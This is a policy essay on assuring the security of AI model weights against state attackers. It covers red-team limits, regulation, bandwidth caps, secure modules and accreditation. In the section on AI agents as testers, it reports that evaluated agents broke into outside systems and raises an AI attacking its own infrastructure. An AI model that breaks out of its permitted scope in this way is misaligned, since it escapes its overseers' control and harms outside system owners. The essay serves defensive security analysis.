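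The agency's defenders had caught red teams before, but according to CISA they were used to internal teams that relied on particular techniques, and an attacker with different techniques got past nearly all their detection rules. The agency could therefore have shown an evaluator an accurate record of catching intruders in exercises, but that record would have been almost no evidence that it could catch CISA's team.

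CISA's team needed only a known flaw, a phishing message and some old passwords, so the exercise showed that attackers far below OC5 could breach the agency. That made it useful, and the agency responded by removing more than 30 percent of its service accounts (logins that programs use) and rebuilding some groups of servers from scratch.

More evidence of this kind comes from the US Department of Defense. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found flaws that threatened the weapon's mission in nearly all the programmes they tested. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. (A defence official told GAO that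 such times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary with months to spend doesn't care whether a password takes hours or days.)

The results contradicted what many programme officials believed. They told GAO that their systems were secure and cited the controls they had installed, though some of the systems had never been tested. One system did restrict each user to a particular role, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. An audit that only checked whether controls were installed would have passed this system, even though an attacker could have gained an administrator's access.

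GAO also explains why the tests understated the problem. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally used methods from the lower three of the department's four tiers of attacker. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Testers with little time also look for the easiest way in and then stop, so a successful attack doesn't reveal every flaw. The Pentagon's testing office has noted that longer tests generally find more.

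One of the weapons did fairly well. Its testers could not get in remotely, although insiders and people with physical access could. Given how such tests usually run, the remote result probably means that people using basic or moderate methods failed to get in within a few weeks. It would be rash to conclude that an intelligence service would also fail.

A team can also test only what its members know how to attack. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on ordinary cyber red teams, none of which mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers may lag behind practice. Still, an AI developer's staff use AI tools that can reach internal systems, and a conventional team might fail to reach the weights because it never tried to manipulate one of them.

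### Two and a half person-years against three thousand

Suppose a developer hires ten experienced people as a red team for three months, which is 2.5 person-years of work. This is a serious commitment by commercial standards, and about the size of an OC3 operation. An OC5 operation with 1,000 specialists working for three years would put in 3,000 person-years, or 1,200 times as much.

A simple model shows how this affects the strength of the evidence from a failure. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a system can withstand a given class of attacker, and that if it can't, an operation of that class would get in 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that an hour of work has the same chance of success whoever does it. The table shows what the evaluator should conclude when the ten-person team fails.

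| Attacker the system should withstand | Size of the attacker's operation | Chance that the team exposes a weak system | Evaluator's confidence after the team fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3 | 2.5 person-years | 95% | 95% |
| OC4 | 100 person-years | 7% | 52% |
| OC5 | 3,000 person-years | 0.25% | 50.1% |

The same failed exercise is strong evidence about criminal gangs and almost no evidence about a state's top-priority operation. The model also overstates the team's ability, because it treats an hour of a consultant's work as equal to an hour from a specialist whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's. To expose 80 percent of the systems that an OC5 operation would usually breach, the developer would need about 1,600 person-years of testing. At the rate implied by RAND's figures (up to $1 billion for 3,000 person-years), each test would cost more than $500 million.

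In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, often at high cost, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They also warn that clients often give teams too few resources, restrict what they may do, and have no way to ensure that someone fixes the flaws the teams find.

Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them are co-founders with equity in it. The paper discloses this at length, stating that several of its recommendations, including specifications for top-tier red-teaming, could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers and asked them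 to look for signs of bias.

The claim that nobody sells an OC5 test is credible despite the conflict of interest, because it follows from RAND's definition and a seller gains little by admitting that its product falls short. The ranking is easier to doubt. The experts consulted for the paper, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, rated specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective of the measures considered, but did not put them among the ten most important.

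### Lending the team what a state would have

Gekker and colleagues want a published specification of what a red team must have to stand in for each class of attacker. Because nobody can hire 1,000 intelligence officers, they propose to give a small team some of what those officers would have obtained. Each part of the proposal deals with a different reason exercises mislead.

| Proposal | Problem it reduces | What stays unmeasured |
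| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated person-years, budget and permitted methods | Clients hire a small team, forbid the useful methods and report a pass | What an attacker with far more people would find |
| Insider credentials | The team can't bribe or threaten real staff | How many employees a state could recruit |
| Network access that stands in for a zero-day | The team has no stock of secret flaws | Whether such a flaw exists, and how many a state holds |
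| Entry to buildings and full knowledge of the design | The team has no years to spend on reconnaissance | Whether staff would notice the reconnaissance |
| Deadlines for repairs, then a retest | Clients file the report and leave the flaws in place | Flaws that the team never found |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Teams gain nothing by looking harder than the contract requires | Flaws beyond the team's skill |

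The deadlines and retests would probably achieve the most for the least money. In one weapon test that GAO reviewed, the programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, two weeks to fix the most urgent flaws and four weeks for the next group. A retest also gives the strongest evidence of any exercise, because it checks whether a particular route still works, which a team can determine with confidence.

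The client chooses and pays the red team, so the team can have an incentive to find nothing, which pleases the client, rather than a humiliating flaw, which may lose it the next contract. Gekker and colleagues propose criteria for approving teams in advance, and outside oversight for the highest levels.

An assumed-breach test starts after the attacker has gained a first foothold, so it measures only the chance of getting from there to the weights. The overall chance of a theft is that chance multiplied by the chance of gaining the foothold. Suppose teams starting with an engineer's login reach the dummy weights in two exercises out of ten. With those same results, the overall risk is about 18 percent if a state has a 90 percent chance of obtaining such a login, and about 1 percent if it has a 5 percent chance.

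A cautious evaluator can report the 20 percent by assuming that the state will certainly get the login. Such tests are worth running because they replace a question nobody can answer (how many ways in does the state have?) with a pessimistic assumption. The test can even overstate the risk, since a real intruder has to get the login first and the security staff might catch the attempt.

The result still depends largely on the choice of assumption. A two-person rule may stop a team with one engineer's login, but a team with both approvers' logins could succeed on the first day. A zero-day in an employee's web browser helps the team much less than one in the device that limits outgoing bandwidth. A test that lends the team a way past one of the eight layers on RAND's SL5 list provides little evidence about an attacker who can get past five.

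Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a way to test defences against tampering with a model during training without settling on a single assumption about the attacker. The red team would start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose these advantages step by step in later rounds until the defenders can detect and block the attack. A developer who applied this to theft would learn how much help an attacker needs to reach the weights. That is more informative than a pass, though the developer would still have to guess how much help a particular state already has.

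They would also run these attacks on a separate test system, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. They admit that this makes the test less realistic, and they aren't confident that it would be realistic enough. Exercises on theft have a milder version of the problem. A dummy file can sit on the real servers, but an attack that might crash the machines serving customers has to happen on a copy.

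### Borrowing a government's attackers

Domestic intelligence agencies are the obvious choice to imitate foreign ones. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA carry out quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, using real zero-day exploits, physical intrusion and social engineering. Gekker and colleagues also favour government-led teams that draw on actual intelligence. The two proposals are not independent, because Sella Nevo is a senior author of both publications and also worked on RAND's 2024 report.

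Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar conclusion and describe in more detail how a testing programme would be run. Intelligence agencies would test the infrastructure, while private firms specialising in machine learning would try to corrupt the models. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the programme could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the companies.

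Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure. It exposed serious weaknesses, and they credit it with prompting the creation of what eventually became Cyber Command. That is good evidence that a government will act on an embarrassing result. But the team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, so the exercise doesn't show how well a government team can imitate the most capable attackers.

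A red team from an agency such as the NSA would come closer to the skill of the most capable attackers than any commercial team. But the agency would be tempted to leave its best exploits out of the exercise, as BUSBY's researchers withheld their most sensitive ones from RAND. If the agency breaks in through a zero-day and explains how, the developer will want the supplier to fix the flaw, and the agency will lose the exploit. If the agency keeps quiet, the developer learns that somebody can get in but not what to repair.

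Even a team that used everything it had would be using flaws from the American stock. Outsiders were slow to rediscover BUSBY's flaws, which suggests that a Chinese or Russian stock could be quite different. A failed attack by the NSA would be the best evidence available that a developer could withstand the skills of a top-tier attacker, but weaker evidence that it could withstand attacks using the particular flaws such an attacker holds. If the result is classified, buyers and foreign regulators would also have to take the government's word for it.

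### What authorities attest for banks and nuclear plants

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires certain financial firms, including banks, to undergo threat-led penetration tests. Testers use intelligence about real attackers to mount a tailored attack on a firm's critical systems while those systems are in use. According to the European Central Bank (2025), the law and its technical standards set out what a test must achieve. TIBER-EU, a non-binding framework, explains how to carry it out.

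The attestation that the bank receives at the end covers the test itself. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) says that it confirms that the test followed the framework's rules and serves as proof that the firm held the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) states that a test does not end in a "pass or fail" and is meant to show strengths and weaknesses. Under the ECB's older *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the bank's board, the intelligence provider and the red team all signed to confirm that they had met the mandatory requirements. The supervising authority could refuse to recognise a test that it thought had broken the rules or their spirit. DORA's attestation includes a list of the documents that the authority examined, according to the European Union's *Annex VIII Details of the attestation of the TLPT*.

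A bank whose testers took over its payment system and a bank whose testers got nowhere can therefore hold the same kind of attestation. This is probably the right design, because if banks could fail, each would have a reason to look for a lenient team and argue for a narrow scope, and the authorities would learn less. The attestation also contains no claims beyond what anyone knows. An AI developer could obtain one on the same terms, and a customer would learn that a qualified team had made a realistic attempt under supervision, but not whether the team got the weights.

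American nuclear plants face a test with something like a pass mark, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in advance the attacking force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. The NRC publishes a general description of this "design basis threat" and keeps the details secret. In 2005 Congress ordered it to carry out mock assaults at least once every three years. Trained intruders with simulated weapons try to get past the plant's guards to equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and afterwards everyone can see whether they reached it.

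The design basis threat also has an upper limit. Section 50.13 of the federal rules on reactors, which dates from 1967, excuses operators from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, and leaves that defence to the state. So a private company has an attacker it can train for, and a mock assault can imitate that attacker quite closely.

AI developers could also be tested against a fixed attacker. A regulator could describe an OC3 or modest OC4 operation in detail, hire people to carry it out, and define what counts as stopping them. The nuclear rule's exclusion of enemy states would be harder to adopt. A foreign army that attacked a reactor would be committing an open act of war, and the prospect of retaliation protects the plant even if its guards can't. Retaliation is a much weaker threat against a foreign service that copies model weights,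 because the theft might never be noticed. Excluding enemy states would also exclude the attackers that governments worry about most when they ask developers to protect their weights.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents that can break into computer systems might make red-teaming much cheaper. Suppose an agent could do the equivalent of one specialist-hour for $10, which is an invented price. The 3,000 person-years in the earlier comparison, or six million hours, would then cost $60 million. A large developer could afford that, and could run a smaller version every week. Gekker and colleagues want continuous checks to supplement occasional audits, and human teams are too scarce and expensive to provide many.

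Agents also let evaluators repeat an exercise exactly. A human team can't forget what it learned last time, but an evaluator can reset a simulated network and start the same agent on it hundreds of times. If the agent fails 299 times in a row, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of just under 1 percent on its chance of success on the next attempt. The evaluator could then change one defence and measure the difference, which would answer Herley's complaint that nobody can tell which measures are effective.

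But 299 runs of one model provide less evidence than attempts by 299 different attackers would. Gekker and colleagues, discussing agents that approve each other's actions, point out that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots. If a model never thinks of trying a certain route, it will miss that route in nearly every run, and the formula will overstate the evidence. Using models from several companies would help a little, and adding people who look where the agents didn't would probably help more.

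The price also falls for attackers. If $60 million buys a developer the labour of an OC5 operation, a state with a budget of $1 billion can buy more than sixteen times as much, and it still has its recruiters and its knowledge of secret flaws. Cheap agents would let a developer check every ordinary weakness far more often, but they wouldn't close the gap with the top class of attackers, because labour is only part of that gap.

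A simulated network is also cleaner than a real one. CISA's team got its privileged passwords from a file that a former employee had left behind, which a replica would probably not have included. Testing the real network brings other risks. Human red teams usually keep to the rules of engagement they sign, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have broken into outside systems during evaluations. A developer that runs agents near its weights would need an isolated network, monitoring that the agents can't reach and someone ready to stop them, and each of these restrictions makes the exercise less like a real attack.

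Developers have one advantage over outside attackers because they can use their own models before release. A company could run its strongest unreleased model against its own defences and repair what it finds while nobody else has a comparable tool. The advantage lasts only until a rival catches up or somebody steals the model. Testing this way also gives the model practice at attacking the systems that contain it. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* took that possibility seriously enough to rank planning for attacks by an AI on its own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

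## What can be checked and promised when the outcome cannot be certified?

None of the main rules on advanced AI requires a developer to prove that a top-tier attacker would fail. They ask for documents that a company can produce and an official can read, such as a list of controls, a description of the company's practices or a statement of which attackers it has in mind.

### What the rules accept now

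The European Union's code for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outcome. Signing is voluntary, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories write a Security Goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against" and must then "obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal".

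The developer sets the goal itself, but the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It covers states only if they count as "other expected threat actors", so the developer has to either argue that it doesn't expect states to attack or show that its measures would work against them.

The measures for showing this have familiar limits. They include frequent red-teaming, bug bounties for public-facing systems, and "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the code doesn't explain. Independent outside reviews are necessary only if the developer judges its own expertise inadequate. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

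California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also follow the framework and make no materially false statement about doing so. The law sets no minimum level of security, and developers may redact details that would help an attacker.

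SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign laboratory copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if the developer had it on video.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, went further. It required a developer to describe protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of harmful unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill as a whole imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act into line with California's law. From January 2027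 a developer must publish a framework that "describes in detail how" it "handles" each listed subject, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with such a requirement. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, repeats California's wording on weights and its condition that a theft must be reported only if it causes injury. Under that text, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, show it the unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report. The lead auditor would sign to certify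 the results.

That signature certifies that the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means that it published a framework and followed it. Unfortunately, the audit gives developers a reason to promise less, because one that promises little and does it gets a clean report, while one that promises a great deal and misses a target has its deviations reported. Even so, an auditor who reads the unredacted framework can discover that a control described in it was never put in place, which readers of the public version could not do.

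The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026. It lists threats to AI data centres and recommends controls. Compliance is voluntary, though the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. The draft leaves out buildings, the supply chain and personnel, which a related project will cover. A state might prefer to attack through these if the computers themselves were well defended.

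| Rule | What it asks about weights | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | A goal that names the attackers, measures to meet it, and assurance that they do | An outcome the developer defines, supported by controls and tests |
| California SB 53 | A published description of practices, which the developer must follow | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A detailed published description | Disclosure |
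| Illinois SB 315 | The same kind of description, plus a yearly outside audit | Disclosure, with an audit of compliance and internal controls |
| NIST's draft | Recommended safeguards for the computing environment | Controls |

At least one developer has asked for stricter rules than these. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a legal duty to keep a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. Each year they would also have to certify that they had followed their own safety framework, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness their penetration tests had found and how far the repairs had progressed.

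The reporting rule would be a clear improvement and would burden an honest company very little. But the proposal gives no test for "robust", so on the central question it is as hard to enforce as New York's discarded clause.

### Limits that hold whatever the flaw

Some claims about the security of model weights don't depend on the attacker's skill. The size of a file and the speed of the connection set a minimum time for copying it, and a secret flaw in the software on either side doesn't change that. Copying 1 terabyte takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes about three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

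The EU code mentions "output rate limiting" as one way to protect weights but gives no figure, and the protection depends mostly on that figure. A thief might also accept a worse copy. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and cutting that to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. The table gives the times for a 1-terabyte model and for its 4-bit copy. The last column assumes that each customer receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token.

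| Limit on outgoing data, per second | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 250-gigabyte version | Customers the site could answer at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megabytes | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes | 500,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 12 days | 3 days | 5,000 |
| 10 kilobytes | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 50 |
| 1 kilobyte | 32 years | 8 years | 5 |

A limit strict enough to stop a patient thief would also keep a popular product from operating. Tight limits therefore suit places where a developer stores or studies an unreleased model, and are much harder to apply where the public uses the model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed whether a developer could go on serving a model at all under SL5 among the open questions.

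A limit also gives defenders time. In Mandiant's cases, espionage intrusions went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, an intruder would have copied 105 gigabytes by then, about a tenth of the full file. An intruder who stayed for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, would have copied 340 gigabytes, which is a third of the full file but more than the whole reduced version.

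An auditor can test a limit on how fast data can leave a room by trying to send data out faster, but whether the limit holds against an attacker depends on how it is enforced. If a program on a router enforces it, an attacker with a zero-day in the router can turn it off, so the limit can fail like any other control. If the only cable leaving the room physically can't carry data any faster, the attacker has to change the hardware, and an inspector can look for a second cable.

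The arithmetic covers only data that goes through the limited connection. The main ways round it are:

- **Other copies.** Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. A backup, a partner's data centre or a disk awaiting disposal is just as useful to a thief.
- **Carrying.** An employee can walk out with a drive, which is why the rooms need searches and locked equipment as well as a slow cable.
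- **Several exits.** If five sites each hold the weights and each allows 10 kilobytes a second, a thief who takes a fifth from each site needs less than eight months.
- **Smaller prizes.** A research secret may be a few lines of code, which would pass through the slowest of these connections in about a second. Distillation needs only the answers that customers legitimately receive, so the limit doesn't affect it.
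- **Use in place.** An intruder who can send questions to the model doesn't need a copy to benefit from it, and may be able to misuse or sabotage it.

Under the EU code, signatories should keep a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The registry deserves as much attention as the speed of the cable, since a physical limit provides no assurance about copies that nobody has listed. It is hard to prove a registry complete, because an auditor who finds no unlisted copies may have missed some, just as a scan that finds no flaws may have missed some.

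### Fewer parts to trust

In security engineering, a system's "trusted base" is the set of parts that must all work for the system to stay secure. Thiergart argued that every addition to a system gives attackers something more to attack, so a developer aiming for SL5 has to look for ways to reduce complexity radically. Complexity also makes security harder to analyse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers only data centres that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant, because the security questions multiply with each further kind of hardware, owner and use.

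Making a program smaller can greatly reduce the number of bugs. At the estimated bug rates that gave 1,000 to 70,000 bugs for Windows 2000 after thorough review, a program of 10,000 lines would have between 0.3 and 20. Nobody can be sure that there are none, but a team could plausibly find them all, or prove that the code matches its specification, as the seL4 project did for a program of about that size.

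Gekker and colleagues include a hardware version of this idea among their priorities, a "tamper-proof secure weight module" that would protect weights against theft or misuse. Their experts ranked it eighth in importance and ranked confidential computing, the general name for enclaves, fourth. In the simplest design, encrypted weights would enter a sealed box that also contains the chips that run the model. The weights would be decrypted only inside the box, and only the model's answers would leave it, through a narrow interface that a small program controls. An auditor could then concentrate on the box and its interface instead of a company's whole network.

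Such a module would face several hard problems. Large models run on many chips, so the module must either be as big as a rack of servers or pass weights to other modules, which brings back some of the complexity it was supposed to remove. Chips also break, and whoever repairs them needs access to the inside of the module. Someone has to load each new model and update the software, and anyone with that power belongs to the trusted base.

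A sealed box is also difficult to inspect. Opening one sample can show that it was sound, but an attacker in the supply chain might have altered another. If the box destroys its keys when it detects tampering, a saboteur can shut down a product by shaking the cabinet. The cheap physical attacks on enclaves are a reason to doubt claims that hardware is tamper-proof. The box would also do little to protect a model in training, because the weights keep changing on thousands of chips.

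The module would probably take years to build. Gekker and colleagues give a "five-plus-year timeline" for reaching SL5 as a whole. Thiergart hoped in 2025 that American laboratories would have the option of SL5 within three years, and the later draft standard aims for 2028 or 2029. These estimates don't flatly contradict each other, because having the option of SL5 takes less than finishing the system. But a developer that needs protection next year can't plan around a module that may arrive after 2030. The developer can start now to shrink the trusted base in ordinary ways, by removing unneeded software and accounts.

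### An argument with its conditions attached

A developer could combine these partial results in an assurance case, a written argument that a system meets a stated goal, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written similar documents for the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft. A case about the security of model weights should also include the date, the attacker considered, the assumptions made and the findings that would invalidate the case.

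In an invented example, Developer X claims that until 1 March next year no OC3 attacker with one recruited insider will be able to copy Model Y. Its argument is short. The weights exist only in two rooms, each room has one outgoing cable that carries at most 10 kilobytes a second, and nobody can enter alone. The evidence consists of the registry, a speed test and the door records. X then lists what would void the case:

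- anyone finds a copy of the weights outside the two rooms;
- an inspector finds a second connection, or a door opens for one person;
- a member of staff with access fails to report an approach by an outsider;
- the developer moves the model to a partner's machines.

An assurance case's main advantages over an ordinary certificate are its date and its list of conditions that would void it. SolarWinds's certificate remained accurate while customers ran a backdoored update. If an assurance case had relied on the strength of P-256 and listed that as an assumption, its readers would have known on 2 December, when the NSA issued its warning, to stop relying on the case until someone had checked.

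The EU code already requires something similar. A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must justify its judgement that a model's risks are acceptable and give "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. The requirement covers a model's risks in general, and a developer could respond with one sentence on theft, but the AI Office is free to expect a full case.

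An assurance case can show where uncertainty is, but can't remove it. If X's argument needs five independent assumptions and a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold. The people who write the case also want it to succeed, and may collect evidence for each step without looking for missing steps. An outside reviewer assigned to break the argument would help. For an OC5 attacker, that reviewer would soon reach an assumption for which no evidence exists, such as "the attacker holds no flaw in the door system". A case that marks this assumption as unsupported is more useful than one that obscures it with a page of controls.

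### Inspectors who stay

Audits and assurance cases describe a system as it was when someone examined it. If a control fails unrecorded for 30 consecutive days in a year, an auditor who tests it on one randomly chosen day has about an 8 percent chance of catching the failure. Testing it every week would be certain to catch it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which runs the mock assaults on power plants, also stations resident inspectors at the plants. They can enter buildings without warning and watch what the staff do. At an AI developer, resident inspectors could try the doors at night, measure the outgoing connection, compare the access list with the people in the room and read an incident report on the day someone writes it. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests without reading them might follow the rules during a yearly audit, but they would struggle to keep that up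 for months.

Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had continued for years with inspectors on the site. A copied file is harder to detect than a hole in steel because copying leaves the original unchanged. Resident inspectors can therefore provide good evidence about whether controls operate, but only weak evidence about whether a careful intruder has got past them.

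Auditors would also be targets for recruitment by attackers, so they should be able to inspect the rooms and logs without having access to the model weights. Illinois's engrossed bill moves toward this by letting developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises.

No government yet runs anything like this for AI security. Anthropic's proposal would support trials of penetration tests run by government agencies, or jointly with them, "as the field matures". Such trials would involve much less oversight than resident inspectors, though they might train future inspectors. Finding those inspectors would be difficult because developers pay very well for the same skills.

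### Accepting the remaining risk

Governments run classified systems without proof that nobody can break into them. In the US, independent assessors test a system's controls and report the weaknesses they find. A senior official, the authorising official, then decides whether the system may operate. The official can refuse, approve it for a limited period or attach conditions such as a deadline for repairs. Approval means that the official has accepted the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

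In this kind of accreditation, a named official must state that the system is worth running even though an OC5 operation might succeed. The assessors don't have to claim that such an operation would fail, which certification can't establish. If the threat changes, the official can withdraw the approval.

Accreditation doesn't make a system secure, however. The CIA network from which Vault 7 leaked was certified and accredited. An authorising official who reads a summary of a system's weaknesses and faces pressure to get it running may approve it too easily, particularly if nobody checks that the conditions of approval are met.

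For AI developers, it is difficult to decide who should accept the risk. An agency that accepts a risk to its own secrets bears much of the loss if it is wrong. The SL5 draft would make a developer's chief security officer the accreditation authority, and that officer would be accepting a risk that falls largely on people who have no dealings with the company. A government official would be better placed to weigh the harm to them, and could see intelligence about who was trying to steal the weights. But an official might also approve a poorly protected system because the government wanted the model quickly.

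The legal basis is also missing. An American official can withhold approval from a federal system, but has no general power to stop a private company from storing its own weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest supporting AI companies that want facility clearances, under which the government approves a contractor's premises for classified work. Each company would need trained security officers and a system for vetting staff, and the scheme would cover only the parts of a company that do classified work. Thiergart doubts that ordinary clearances would suit the industry, because they take too long, many of its technical staff aren't American citizens, and strict compartments would slow research. An accreditation scheme for weights would probably need its own rules on all three points.

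### Checklists against promises nobody can check

Critics can say that these substitutes lead back to checklists. If a regulator stops asking whether an attacker would fail, developers will do what the regulator can count, and attackers will exploit whatever that leaves out. This worry is well supported. The officials who told GAO that their weapons were secure cited their controls, and RAND warned that its own benchmark could have this effect. The assurance case is the best protection among the five, because it makes the developer explain why its controls should stop a particular attacker. But these explanations can also become routine and be copied from one year to the next.

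Opponents answer that a duty nobody can check is worse than a checklist. Neither the developer nor the regulator can tell in advance whether the developer has satisfied a duty to be "robust", so the duty will either have no effect or take effect only after a theft, when the attacker already has the copy.

Enforcement after a theft also gives a developer a reason not to monitor for thefts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fine for losing the weights is $1 billion and the chance of a theft is 30 percent a year. A developer that notices 20 percent of thefts expects to pay $60 million a year, if nobody else reports them. If better monitoring lets it notice 90 percent, the expected fine rises to $270 million, even though its weights are no less safe. A lawmaker could reduce this effect by fining developers heavily for concealing a theft and lightly, or not at all, for a theft they report promptly.

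Each side is right about a different class of attacker. For OC3, a hired team can test whether a developer meets an outcome duty, so a checklist is unnecessary. For OC5 no such test exists, and a bare duty to resist would give a developer no guidance on what to build. The deleted New York clause shows how hard it is to cover both classes in one sentence. "Sophisticated actors" includes both a competent criminal gang and the best intelligence service in the world, and a court would have had to decide after a theft which of them the legislature meant.
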